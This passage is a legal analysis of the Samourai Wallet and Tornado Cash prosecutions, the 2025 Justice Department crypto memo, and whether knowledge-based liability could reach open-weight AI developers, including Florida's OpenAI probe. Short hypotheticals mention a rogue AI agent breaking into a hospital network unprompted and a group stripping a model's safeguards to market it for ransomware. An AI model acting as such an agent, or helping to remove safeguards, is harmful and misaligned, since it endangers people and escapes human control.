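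More than $2 billion in bitcoin passed through the two features, and Samourai earned over $6 million in fees. The government's figure for criminal proceeds rose from $100 million in the indictment to more than $237 million at sentencing. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) lists drug trafficking, hacking, fraud, murder-for-hire schemes and a child pornography website among the sources. The $237 million is about 12 percent of the total, close to the share that Storm's lawyers accepted for Tornado Cash. The true share could be higher, because the government's figure includes only what investigators could trace and mixers are designed to defeat tracing.

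The founders' messages were the government's best evidence. On Dread, a darknet forum, a user asked for "secure methods to clean dirty BTC", and Hill answered that Whirlpool was "a much better option" than a rival. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025) also says the two men followed the proceeds of a hack of a social media platform in the summer of 2020. Rodriguez publicly urged the hackers to "feed" the money into Whirlpool. When the hackers chose another mixer, the founders expressed disappointment online. According to prosecutors, Rodriguez had decided to offer a 20 percent discount on Whirlpool fees because of the hack. Samourai's marketing materials named "Dark/Grey Market participants" among its expected customers.

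Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Samourai's June 2022 reply to a politician's post about Russian oligarchs using cryptocurrency to evade sanctions, "Welcome new Russian oligarch Samourai Wallet users", could easily have been a joke. Rodriguez's description of mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", in a private chat, may have been one too. The Dread exchange is much harder to explain away, because Hill was recommending his service to someone who had just said that the coins were dirty. According to DL News' *Samourai Wallet dev gets max sentence in a case closely watched by privacy advocates*, Hill later admitted that inviting hackers and other criminals had "spiraled well beyond acceptable limits".

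The evidence against Storm was mostly about what he knew and tolerated. An invitation to launder money also suggests that the developer wanted the crime to happen, which makes it evidence of specific intent. A jury could have convicted Rodriguez and Hill without deciding whether a developer is guilty if he merely knows about criminal users and carries on.

### The dispute over FinCEN's opinion

On 23 August 2023, the day agents arrested Storm, prosecutors working on the Samourai case called Kevin O'Connor, who led the virtual assets section of FinCEN's enforcement division, and Lorena Valente of FinCEN's policy division. One of the prosecutors, Andrew Chan, emailed his supervisors a summary. Burlingame (2025), a lawyer for the two founders, later attached it to a letter to the court.

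Chan wrote that FinCEN's guidance had generally focused on custody. Samourai did not hold its users' keys, which would "strongly suggest that Samourai is NOT acting as an MSB" (a money services business, which must register). The officials accepted that prosecutors could argue that Samourai had "functional control" of the coins. But the guidance had never addressed that idea, and Chan warned that it "could be a difficult argument for us". The officials did not know what FinCEN's policy committee would decide if asked.

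In Reason's *Keonne Rodriguez on Bitcoin, Privacy, and Going to Prison* (2026), Rodriguez said that FinCEN had replied "in writing, in black and white" that Samourai was not a money transmitter. But the document is a prosecutor's note of a call with two officials who would not predict FinCEN's position. It is still awkward for the government, because six months after the call it charged the founders with failing to register.

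On 1 April 2025 the defence learned of the call, after asking specifically for any communications with FinCEN. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant. Judge Richard Berman, who then had the case, required them to do so within two weeks of the charges, which Burlingame calculated as 8 May 2024. Burlingame asked for a hearing on the delay and argued that the Justice Department's new memo on digital assets required prosecutors to drop the case anyway.

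Prosecutors answered that they had nothing to remedy. Bitcoin Magazine's *Prosecution In Samourai Wallet Case Affirms It Did Not Violate The Brady Rule* reported that they had disclosed the call about seven months before the trial date, and that the defence still had time to use it. L33tz's *SDNY Petitions Court To Deny Samourai Wallet Hearing Seeking Remedy For Withheld Evidence* reported that they also called it the "informal, individual opinion" of two FinCEN employees, and argued that opinions about the law are not *Brady* material and that FinCEN's guidance does not bind courts. They added that the laundering charge did not depend on FinCEN at all. The Rage reported that the defence called the call "classic Brady" because it supported the founders' claim that they had honestly believed they were within the law.

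The government's argument about timing was strong, since courts in New York generally find no violation when the defence receives the evidence early enough to use it at trial. Its argument about the content was weaker, because a jury could more easily believe that the founders had read the guidance in good faith if FinCEN's own staff read it the same way. Rodriguez had said publicly in 2021 that a mixing service needed a licence only if it took custody, and Hill told the court that a lawyer gave the company the same advice in 2020. However, Rodriguez's account of relying on FinCEN's 2019 guidance conflicts with the indictment. He told Reason that Samourai launched Whirlpool after FinCEN issued the guidance, which is dated 9 May, but the indictment dates the launch to around April of that year.

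In any case, good faith about licences answers only the registration charge, because branch (C) does not depend on registration.

No court settled the dispute in a reasoned opinion. *Crypto Trial of Samourai Wallet Set for Nov 3* (Lee, 2025) reports from the docket that the case passed to Judge Denise Cote on 9 July 2025. Rodriguez says that when the defendants first appeared before her, she announced that she had read the defence's motions and denied them all, without hearing argument or giving reasons.

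### Why they pleaded guilty

Each founder pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business knowing that it moved criminal proceeds. This offense falls under branch (C) of Section 1960, under which the jury convicted Storm a week later. Prosecutors dropped the laundering charge in return. The founders agreed to forfeit $237.8 million, but the government accepted about $6.4 million, the fees Samourai had earned, to satisfy the order. Rodriguez also gave up his right to appeal any prison term of five years or less, according to Inner City Press.

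The sentencing figures explain much of the decision to plead guilty. The Block's *US prosecutors seek five-year prison terms for Samourai Wallet founders* (2025) reports that prosecutors used the federal guidelines, which are advisory, to calculate a range of 168 to 210 months (14 to 17.5 years) for each man. The five-year maximum for the remaining charge overrode that range, but a laundering conviction would have allowed a longer sentence. Suppose a developer expects 15 years if a jury convicts him of laundering and, optimistically, no prison if it doesn't. If he thinks the chance of conviction is above one in three, pleading guilty gives him a shorter expected sentence, even if he gets the full five years. Storm's jury later deadlocked on laundering, but Rodriguez and Hill had to decide before they knew that.

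Rodriguez told Reason that he feared a judge with a reputation for severity would sentence him to 25 years, the maximum for the two charges combined. He said that losing the motions convinced him to plead guilty.

A guilty plea does not test the prosecution's legal theory, because nobody argues against it. The defendant admits the offence, and the judge checks that the admission is voluntary and has some basis in fact. Judge Cote therefore never had to explain how Samourai could "transfer" coins that stayed under their owners' keys. She also did not have to answer in writing the defence's argument that knowing about a customer's crime does not make the seller a party to it. Rodriguez's lawyers had based that argument on *United States v. Falcone*, a 1940 Supreme Court case about people who supplied sugar to bootleggers.

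The pleas do show that prosecutors can obtain prison terms for the makers of non-custodial software without winning those arguments. Prosecutors had damaging messages and two charges, one carrying up to 20 years and the other up to five. This kind of pressure is not specific to cryptocurrency. A developer who released an AI model and faced a serious charge and a lesser one over the same conduct would have the same reason to plead guilty, even with a good legal defence to both. Prosecutors would first need a serious charge that fitted the conduct.

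### The sentences

Prosecutors asked for the full five years for both men, and the probation office recommended three and a half. Rodriguez asked for a year and a day, and Hill for no further time in custody. Cote gave Rodriguez five years on 6 November 2025 and Hill four years on 19 November, and fined each $250,000.

The two sides described the crime differently. In their sentencing memorandum, prosecutors wrote that the case was "not predicated on a regulatory lapse" and rested on the founders' desire to help criminals. They relied heavily on the laundering allegations, although they had dropped the laundering charge. Rodriguez's lawyers admitted less. They wrote that he had not set out to build a laundering tool, but had learned that some users were moving criminal money and "nonetheless continued operating the business", which they called criminal conduct. Later prosecutors may quote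 that sentence because it implies that continuing to operate with that knowledge is enough for guilt. But it comes from a plea for leniency by a man who had already admitted guilt, and no court has to follow it.

Cote leaned towards the prosecutors' version. Morris, in *Keonne Rodriguez Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison, $250,000 Fine*, quotes her as saying that protecting financial privacy was a good motive but that she did not think it was "really at stake here". She found that Rodriguez's letter to her did not acknowledge the suffering he had helped to cause, and said he was still "functioning with moral blinders on". Rodriguez told her he was truly remorseful. A month later, he told Reason that he had thought he was on the right side of the law.

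### The campaign for a pardon

Supporters began a petition asking President Trump to pardon both men. Trump had already pardoned Ross Ulbricht, who created the Silk Road drug market, and Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance. Gizmodo compared the Samourai case with Zhao's. Zhao had pleaded guilty over weak anti-laundering controls at Binance, which, unlike Samourai, held its customers' money, and had received a four-month sentence.

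On 15 December 2025 a reporter asked Trump about Rodriguez. Trump replied, "I've heard about it, I'll look at it", and told Attorney General Pam Bondi to examine the case, according to The Block's *Trump to review pardon for Samourai Wallet co-founder Keonne Rodriguez* (2025). Rodriguez was due to enter prison four days later. He was still in prison in April 2026, when Reason published its interview. The introduction mentioned no clemency for either man.

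The White House says Trump is most interested in pardoning people whom a "weaponized" Justice Department prosecuted too harshly under President Biden, according to *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions in punishments* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026). The founders fit that description only in part, because Biden's Justice Department charged them but Trump's accepted their guilty pleas and asked for the maximum sentence. A pardon would free them without deciding whether the law covers non-custodial software, so prosecutors could bring the same charge against another developer.

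## The 2025 Justice Department memo and how prosecutors have applied it

On 7 April 2025, three months before Storm's trial, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche sent the Justice Department's staff a memo titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". He accused the Biden administration of a "reckless strategy" towards cryptocurrency and told prosecutors to stop using criminal charges to set the industry's rules. The department still tried Storm and obtained prison sentences for the founders of Samourai Wallet. Whether these prosecutions broke the new policy depends on narrow wording in the memo, most of it about Section 1960.

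### What Blanche told prosecutors

Blanche wrote the memo to carry out an executive order by President Trump on digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies and other blockchain tokens. The law firm Greenberg Traurig quotes him as calling the industry "critical to the Nation's economic development and innovation". He also thought prosecutors had been doing regulators' work. "The Department of Justice is not a digital assets regulator," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Scales Back Cryptocurrency Enforcement* (2025).

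His main promise was that the department would no longer target exchanges, mixers or offline wallets "for the acts of their end users or unwitting violations of regulations". But he allowed prosecutors to pursue such a business if the investigation served the department's remaining priorities, which are to prosecute people who victimise investors in digital assets and people who use digital assets to further crimes such as terrorism, drug and human trafficking, organised crime, hacking and gang financing.

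This exception is wide. If a developer learns that hackers are laundering stolen coins through his mixer and keeps it running, his lawyers would say prosecutors were targeting him for his users' acts, and prosecutors would say they were pursuing a hacking case. In *The DOJ Crypto Memo Is Not A Carte Blanche*, L0la L33tz asks whom the department counts as using digital assets to further a crime, since the phrase could cover the thief alone or the developer as well. Blanche wrote that prosecutors would pursue cartels and terrorist groups but not the platforms those groups use, which favours the developer. But he also wrote that charging decisions must depend on the facts of each case.

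Blanche's second instruction limited charges for what he called regulatory violations. *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets*, by Cohen, Wible and colleagues, lists these as unlicensed money transmitting under branches (A) and (B) of Section 1960, breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act (the main anti-laundering law for financial businesses), and failures to register under securities and commodities law. Prosecutors should not charge any of these in a digital assets case unless they have evidence that the defendant knew of the requirement and violated it "willfully". Exceptions require the Deputy Attorney General's approval.

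Critics doubted that this changed much. L0la L33tz argued that prosecutors could never charge unwitting violations, because these laws already required a guilty mind. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the Bank Secrecy Act's criminal provisions already required wilfulness, and thought that in practice wilfulness might differ little from the "knowing" standard in Section 1960. They are right about the Bank Secrecy Act, but the change to Section 1960 is larger than they suggest. Under branch (A), a person who knowingly runs a money transmitting business can be guilty without knowing that he needed a licence, but the memo requires prosecutors to have evidence that he also knew this. This helps a developer who has never heard of the rule, or who honestly read FinCEN's guidance as exempting him.

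The policy's most important limit is in a footnote, where Blanche excluded branch (C), on moving money known to be criminal. *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen* (Norris, Wenthold and colleagues, 2026), a brief for a software developer who is suing the government, adds that the same footnote describes the limits on registration charges as discretionary and "not required by law". Blanche was therefore telling prosecutors to hold back, without conceding that the earlier charges had misread the statute.

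Defendants can't enforce a policy of this kind. Justice Department memos usually include a disclaimer to that effect. One on guidance documents, for example, disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. If prosecutors violate the policy by charging a developer, he can complain to Blanche's office, but he has no right to have a judge dismiss the case on that ground. The Samourai founders' lawyer argued that the memo required prosecutors to drop their case, but the case continued.

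Blanche also disbanded the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team. The Biden administration had created it to target exchanges, mixers and others "enabling the misuse of cryptocurrency", the Tribune Chronicle (2025) reported. He told the Market Integrity and Major Frauds Unit to stop its cryptocurrency work. With fewer specialists, the department will probably bring fewer new cases, whatever the policy permits. But the U.S. Attorney's office in Manhattan, which charged Storm and the Samourai founders, remained.

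Some in the industry treated the memo as protection. ACINQ, which had withdrawn its non-custodial Phoenix wallet from the United States after the Samourai arrests, announced the wallet's return the day after Blanche signed the memo. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center praised the memo and said prosecutors should leave alone "the developers of good tools that bad guys happen to use", according to the Tribune Chronicle. The law firm Pillsbury was more cautious, saying that the practical effect on prosecutions "may be limited".

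### Galeotti's promise to developers

On 21 August 2025, fifteen days after the verdict against Storm, Matthew R. Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, spoke at an industry conference in Jackson, Wyoming. He said Blanche had asked him to come, and he went further than the memo had (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*).

The best-known line of the speech was that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". This conceded little, since Storm's prosecutors also accepted that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. Galeotti was more precise about aiding and abetting and conspiracy. He said both require specific intent, so a person who merely contributes code to an open-source project, without meaning to assist a crime or join a conspiracy, is not criminally liable. This restates existing law, so it applies equally to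 any other kind of software. It also leaves prosecutors free to argue that a jury should infer intent from what a developer knew and did.

Galeotti added a limit on charges under branch (C), which Blanche had not limited. He said the department would not approve new charges under it where the evidence showed that software was "truly decentralized and solely automates peer-to-peer transactions", and where a third party, such as a developer, lacked "custody and control" of users' assets. His reason was fairness, since many developers had relied on regulatory guidance suggesting that non-custodial software was not a money transmitting business. Prosecutors could take that reliance into account even though the guidance did not bind them.

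Galeotti did not define "truly decentralized". The Tornado Cash pools would meet almost any definition, because nobody can alter them or switch them off. But prosecutors described Tornado Cash as also including a website that the founders paid for and a register of relayers, and that larger system might not qualify. Samourai's mixing feature almost certainly would not, since it could not run without the founders' server.

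The software must also "solely" automate transactions between users, which could exclude a product that comes with other services, such as the extra hops of Samourai's Ricochet. Galeotti said that prosecutors would consider all of a person's conduct and the services he provides "end-to-end", so a developer could not rely only on the decentralised part of his product.

The condition about custody is ambiguous. Galeotti may have meant that a developer is safe if he lacks either custody or control, or only if he lacks both. A developer who holds no keys plainly lacks custody, but prosecutors in the Samourai case considered arguing that the founders had "functional control" of the coins. Under the second reading, prosecutors could still make that argument.

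The promise covered only "new" charges, so it did not protect Storm, Rodriguez or Hill. Even when a developer meets every condition, "other charges may be appropriate" if he had criminal intent. Galeotti's examples were money laundering, sanctions violations and, potentially, the underlying crime. The first two carry much longer maximum sentences than Section 1960.

The promise still has some value for future developers, because every conviction in the two mixer cases was under branch (C). A prosecutor who followed Galeotti's speech would have to prove laundering or sanctions charges, and neither case has yet produced a conviction on those.

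### The cases that went ahead

The first visible result of the memo came on 30 April 2025, when federal prosecutors in New Jersey agreed to drop *United States v. Scanlon*. They had accused a man of conspiring to transmit ordinary money and digital assets without registering with FinCEN. They gave no reason for dropping the case, but the charge rested only on branch (B), the kind of charge Blanche had discouraged. *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* (Raymond and Akbari, 2025) compares the case with what happened to the mixer developers.

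Prosecutors in the Samourai case asked the judge to pause the case while they considered the memo, CoinDesk reported. On 15 May, the Manhattan office told Judge Failla that it would drop the registration theory against Storm and take the rest of the case to trial. It had reviewed the case with Blanche's office, and both had found the prosecution consistent with the "letter and spirit" of the memo, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Advances Money Laundering Case Against Tornado Cash Founder* (2025). On 24 June, prosecutors obtained a new indictment of the Samourai founders without the registration charge, and two days later they told the court that they had dropped the charge because of the memo.

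The memo changed the charges, but the defendants were still convicted. It may even have hurt Storm, because Judge Failla kept FinCEN's guidance from the jury after prosecutors dropped the registration charge.

The department has a good argument that it followed its own policy. Blanche had explicitly said that branch (C) was out of scope, and had listed hacking among the crimes he still wanted to pursue. The government accused Storm of helping North Korean hackers move stolen money. The Samourai founders had invited criminals to use their service, so their case is hard to describe as prosecuting developers for what their users did. Prosecutors stayed on the same course after Galeotti's speech. In November 2025 they asked for the maximum sentence for both Samourai founders, and in March 2026 they sought to retry Storm on the laundering and sanctions counts, which are among the "other charges"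 that Galeotti had reserved.

Critics reply that the policy permitted these cases only because Blanche had written it to allow them. Branches (B) and (C) both apply only to a "money transmitting" business, so dropping branch (B) concedes nothing on the central question of whether software that never holds anyone's money is such a business. If it is not, neither charge is available. Norris and colleagues stress that prosecutors were still defending the broad reading in Storm's case in November 2025.

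Raymond and Akbari expected the memo's effects to be "relatively muted". Raymond is a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and the pair's firm filed a brief supporting the defence in Storm's case. They note that the department had often charged defendants under branch (C) before the memo, and that even when it used branch (B) alone, it tended to choose platforms that criminals had used. When it charged the companies behind two cryptocurrency exchanges, Aux Cayes Fintech and Peken Global (which does business as KuCoin), the court papers cited sanctions evasion on both exchanges. On this view, prosecutors have changed the subsection they cite more than the kind of business they pursue.

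The critics are right about the memo, but their argument about the speech is weaker. Blanche's memo gave people like Storm almost no protection, because the government was always going to say that they knew about the criminal money. Galeotti's speech did promise some protection to a developer who knows that criminals use his software but runs no service around it. Prosecutors had filed charges in both mixer cases before he spoke, so neither case shows whether the department will keep that promise.

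### Lewellen asks a court in advance

Michael Lewellen, a developer in Texas, wanted a stronger assurance than a promise. He wrote Pharos, software for crowdfunding in cryptocurrency. An organiser sets a target and a deadline, and supporters send money to a smart contract. If the campaign reaches its target in time, the contract pays the recipient and sends a set fee to Lewellen. Otherwise it refunds the supporters. Outsiders cannot identify the donors' addresses. Lewellen could not alter the contract or access the money, but he would pay for and maintain a website where people start campaigns.

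In January 2025 he sued the Attorney General and asked a federal court to declare that publishing Pharos would not violate Section 1960. He also argued that the government's reading of the statute violated his rights to free speech and due process. The government asked the court to dismiss the suit and wrote that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute" because it knew too little about Pharos.

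A plaintiff who brings such a suit before being charged must show a credible threat of prosecution to have standing. Judge Reed O'Connor found no such threat and dismissed the case on 25 March 2026. He accepted that Pharos was non-custodial like the mixers, but held that "similarity of the tools does not establish similarity of conduct". The government had taken its broad view of Section 1960 when pursuing money laundering, and Lewellen had no plans to launder money. O'Connor also cited Blanche's memo as a reason to think the threat was low.

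Lewellen appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which had ruled for Tornado Cash's users in *Van Loon*. In the brief of 1 July 2026, Norris and colleagues argue that standing depends on the facts when the suit began, and Blanche wrote the memo about three months later. They add that the memo would increase the threat in any case. Because Lewellen has read the government's arguments and knows that prosecutors might expect him to register, they could call his failure to register wilful. He could answer that disagreeing with prosecutors in good faith is not a wilful violation, but he might have to make that argument as a criminal defendant.

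Branch (C) also worries him, even though he does not intend to move criminal money. Anyone could start a campaign on Pharos, and someone would probably use one to raise money for something illegal eventually. Prosecutors do not always have to prove that a defendant actually knew. In the Bitcoin Fog case, they asked for a jury instruction on "deliberate ignorance", which lets jurors treat someone who avoided learning the truth as if he had known it.

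O'Connor reasonably distinguished Lewellen from Storm, because a crowdfunding developer with no known criminal users is a much less likely target. Lewellen's strongest argument is the one about timing. If he loses, the result would be odd, because Blanche's policy gives developers no enforceable rights but would have helped the government keep one of them from getting a binding answer. A victory on appeal would only return the case to O'Connor's court, which has not yet considered whether Section 1960 covers Pharos.

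Lewellen therefore still has no court-ordered protection. Congress could provide protection by statute, and in July 2026 it was considering the CLARITY Act, which supporters say would exempt people who create and publish non-custodial software.

### FinCEN withdraws its mixer rule

Blanche had said that "President Trump's actual regulators" would deal with the industry's rules, but some of them were also reducing enforcement. The day after the memo, the acting head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission told her staff to follow the memo's charging policy and give less priority to registration cases without evidence of wilfulness.

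On 5 October 2026 FinCEN, the agency whose guidance is at the centre of the mixer cases, withdrew a Biden-era proposal on mixing, together with a 2020 proposal on transactions with wallets that users hold themselves. It cited the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and a wish for rules that are "fit-for-purpose" (FinCEN, 2026). The mixing proposal, *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023), would have treated mixing as a class of transactions "of primary money laundering concern". It would have required US financial institutions, including banks and exchanges, to keep records of transactions that involved mixing and report them to the government. Ransomware was one of the crimes it was meant to combat (Pape, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, 2026).

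The withdrawal makes mixers easier to use, since an exchange won't have to file a special report when a customer's coins arrive from one. It does little for mixer developers, because the duties would have fallen on financial institutions and Section 1960 is unchanged. FinCEN also did not say whether non-custodial software can be a money transmitter. Steptoe had complained in 2025 that the agency's guidance dated from 2019 and left key questions open, particularly about decentralised finance. If regulators do not answer those questions, judges will have to answer them in criminal cases, which Blanche said he wanted to avoid.

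### Which of the reasons reach AI developers

The memo covers only digital assets, so someone who releases an AI model could not ask the department to apply it, even as a matter of discretion, unless the case also involved cryptocurrency. But several of the reasons Blanche and Galeotti gave are not about money.

The objection to making law by indictment applies most broadly. Galeotti said criminal laws must give fair notice of what they forbid, and that the department should not leave innovators guessing about what could lead to prosecution. An open-weight developer could make the same objection if prosecutors stretched the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover the publication of weights. Mixer developers had a stronger claim in one way, because they could point to years of FinCEN guidance that appeared to exempt them. An open-weight developer would need a comparable official statement about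 hacking law to show that the government had misled them.

Galeotti's view that a neutral tool's developer should not answer for another person's misuse would also apply to open-weight AI developers. If a criminal orders an agent to break into a hospital's network, prosecutors can charge the criminal and leave the well-intentioned releaser alone. But this reasoning assumes that someone else has committed a crime. When a rogue AI agent breaks in without orders, there may be no such person, and Galeotti did not address in his speech whether the releaser should then face more or less risk of prosecution.

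Blanche's limits on particular charges would be of little use to someone who releases model weights, because they cover licensing and registration offences, and that person would more plausibly face a charge unrelated to licensing. Galeotti's conditions about custody and peer-to-peer transactions also have no direct equivalent for open-weight models. The closest would be the difference between a company that only publishes weights and one that also runs the model for customers on its own servers. Galeotti's remark about considering services "end-to-end" suggests that prosecutors would look harder at the second company.

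Blanche's economic reason could also apply to AI, another important industry, but he was carrying out an order about financial technology. The department would have to decide separately to extend the same restraint to AI developers. Even an identical memo for AI might not protect them in the cases that matter most, because Blanche left hacking, which includes break-ins by AI agents, on the list of crimes that prosecutors should pursue.

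## The case for charging developers who know of criminal use

Defenders of the mixer convictions can agree with Galeotti that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. In their view, the government prosecuted three men for continuing to run a business after they learned that it served criminals, not for writing the code it ran on. By that reasoning, an AI developer who knowingly keeps serving criminals should be prosecuted too. Federal prosecutors made the argument about mixers at Storm's trial. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has come closest to extending it to AI, in a criminal investigation of OpenAI that he opened in April 2026. Neither addressed published weights, and the argument fits some developers who release weights far better than others.

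### The argument in four steps

The case for charging developers begins with what they knew. Every maker of phones or cars knows that some customers are criminals, so general awareness of crime can't be enough to justify charges. Storm knew more, because victims wrote to him about particular thefts. After the 2022 theft whose proceeds the Lazarus Group laundered, he texted colleagues that they were "done for", according to the law firm Venable's commentary *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment*. An FBI witness who had traced the coins attributed roughly half of the money that went through the mixer between 2020 and 2022 to 16 large hacks and scams, while Storm's lawyers accepted a figure of 15 percent. The argument works with either figure because it depends on Storm having heard of specific thefts.

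A developer is guilty only if he kept providing the service after learning of the criminal use. Storm kept paying for the website and improving it after the victims' letters arrived. If he had resigned on the day of the first letter, he would not have helped any thieves after that.

Profit helps explain why the developer carried on. A developer who earns more when thieves use his product has a reason to want their business, though a person who helps a thief for nothing can be just as guilty. Prosecutors told Storm's jury that "the real money wasn't in protecting privacy for regular folks".

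The last step is to show that the developer could have added a safeguard but refused, which answers the excuse that he could do nothing. Prosecution witnesses testified that Storm could have changed the software to keep criminals out. He could have changed the website in this way, but not the pools.

Uthmeier reasons similarly about OpenAI. "They design, they control, and they significantly profit from these AI chatbots," he said in September, as reported in FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). When he opened the investigation, he said people should answer for it if they knew that such dangerous behaviour "might take place" and "still turned to profit", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The word "might" weakens the first step considerably, because a company that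 knows its product might contribute to a shooting knows much less than Storm did when he read about thefts that had already happened.

A civil verdict against Meta in New Mexico suggests what stronger evidence would look like. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, describe evidence that the company had received repeated warnings about harm to children on its platforms, kept the design choices that contributed to it and misled the public about safety. They expect prosecutors to look for a similar internal record at an AI company. A criminal conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the New Mexico jury had to apply.

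The argument awkwardly puts a company that searches for abuse at greater legal risk than one that never looks, because what it learns could be used to convict it. Prosecutors can reply that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, and Ramsden and Loring think a criminal case could depend on whether a company's failure to act was "willful blindness" or a technical limitation. That reply would be strong against a hosted service that had switched off its monitoring, but it is weak against a developer who releases model weights, because the developer cannot see what happens to downloaded copies.

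### What a releaser still controls

The argument depends on the developer continuing to do something after learning of the crime. The mixer developers continued to do a good deal, including running a website and a server and collecting fees. The table compares each thing they ran or earned with its nearest counterpart for a released model.

| What the mixer developers ran or earned | Nearest counterpart for a released model | What the releaser can still do |
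|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash's pools, which nobody can alter or remove | Copies of the weights that people have already downloaded | Nothing |
| Tornado Cash's website, which prepared each deposit | Hosting downloads on a public site | Take the file down, which stops new downloads from that page only |
| Samourai's coordinator server, which arranged each mix | A paid interface to the model on the releaser's own servers | Monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts |
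| Improvements to the website and the app | Updates, in the form of new versions of the model | Withhold the next version, while old copies keep working |
| Hill's advice to a forum user with "dirty" coins | Technical support for people who run the model | Stop helping a user known to be a criminal |
| The sanctions filter | Enforcement of a licence that forbids criminal use | Withdraw permission or sue, without being able to disable the copy |
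| Fees and TORN tokens | Revenue from hosted access, support or paid licences | Refuse the money, though free downloads bring in none |

The biggest obstacle to applying this argument to releasers of open-weight models is its second step, which requires the developer to act after learning of the criminal use. Mixer developers tend to learn of a crime while they are still serving the criminal. A thief who laundered money through Tornado Cash's website every week kept using the founders' service after they heard about him. Releasers tend to learn of a crime after they have served the criminal, because a gang needs to download the weights only once. If it downloaded them in March and the releaser learned of the gang in May, the releaser may have done nothing for it since the download.

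If a developer learns of criminal use only after releasing a model, prosecutors' most likely option is to base the charge on a later version. Suppose a company publishes a model in January, a hospital reports in March that a gang used it in a break-in, and in June the company publishes a version that is better at finding flaws in software. The June release is a new act, and the company knew about the gang when it published. But the new version also goes to the security staff who find and repair those flaws, and Judge Failla doubted that an improvement which benefits good and bad users equally could make a developer guilty. The case would be much stronger if the company had added a feature that only the gang wanted.

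Licence terms give a releaser very little control. An operator willing to break into a hospital won't be deterred by a software licence, and the releaser often has no idea who holds a copy. Prosecutors could still use the terms as evidence. The sanctions filter hurt Storm's defence because he and the other founders had allegedly agreed in private that it would fail. A releaser whose staff wrote in internal emails that its ban on criminal use was just for show would have a similar problem.

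The profit step of the argument is also weaker for open-weight developers. One more criminal download adds almost nothing to a company's value, whereas a mixer that charges a percentage earns more from a large theft than from a small honest payment. Some developers do gain indirectly when more people use their models, because popularity attracts investors and paying customers, much as heavier use raised the value of TORN.

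### Three kinds of releaser

A researcher who only uploads a model gives prosecutors almost no basis for a charge, because she provides no service after the upload and earns nothing from it. Her closest equivalent would be a Tornado Cash founder who had written the pools, given up control and never run a website, and prosecutors agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. She can still delete the download page, so if a hospital's lawyer writes to her about a gang using the model and she leaves the page up, a prosecutor could call that continued service. However, the gang already has its copy, so the page now helps only other people.

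A company that publishes weights and also sells hosted access resembles Samourai when it runs the model for a paying customer, because Samourai's customers needed its server every time. If the company's staff learn that a customer is using the model to break into hospitals, and they keep the account open and continue billing, all four steps apply. For the weights people download, the company is in the same position as the researcher.

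The two halves can also interact if the company closes the gang's account and the gang downloads the same model free the next day. Thieves could get around Tornado Cash's filter just as easily. A prosecutor would argue that the company knew its ban was useless, and might cite Galeotti's remark about considering a developer's services "end-to-end". The company could persuasively answer that closing the account stopped everything it still had the power to stop. It would lose that answer if it had told the public or the police that the ban would work.

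A group that strips a model's safeguards and advertises the result to criminals is the easiest to charge, even if it uploads the file once and asks for no money. The advertisement matters more than the removal of safeguards, which isn't enough by itself because people also want these models for lawful purposes, such as security research or fiction that the original model refuses to write. A darknet forum post recommending the model for ransomware would be the same kind of evidence as Hill's recommendation of Whirlpool to someone with dirty coins. It would show that the group wanted the crimes to happen, so prosecutors would hardly need to prove continued service or profit. To convict the group of aiding and abetting, they would still have to find a crime committed with that model, which may be difficult when nobody logs what a private copy does.

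### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded at least five others. Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* that prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with murder and attempted murder, and intend to seek the death penalty. The court scheduled his trial for 19 October 2026, and its files list more than 200 AI messages as evidence.

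According to Uthmeier, Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would encounter the most people on campus. He also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026. He relies on section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, reproduced in Public.Law's *Principal in first degree*, which covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence that someone then commits or attempts. Florida can charge and punish the helper as it would the person who carried out the crime, even if the helper was absent. The statute applies to every state crime, regardless of licensing or type of business.

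Uthmeier stated his theory in the Florida Attorney General's Office press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*: "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The comparison assumes intent, the element prosecutors would find hardest to prove. A person who answered Ikner's series of questions could have seen the plan take shape, and a jury could infer from the answers that this person meant to help. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to find that intent in the company, normally through the people who work for it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to a summary in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

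Uthmeier seems aware of the difficulty. He called the inquiry "uncharted territory" and said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Only "who knew what" is plainly about a guilty mind. What an executive "should have done" is a question of negligence, which is not enough to convict someone of aiding a murder.

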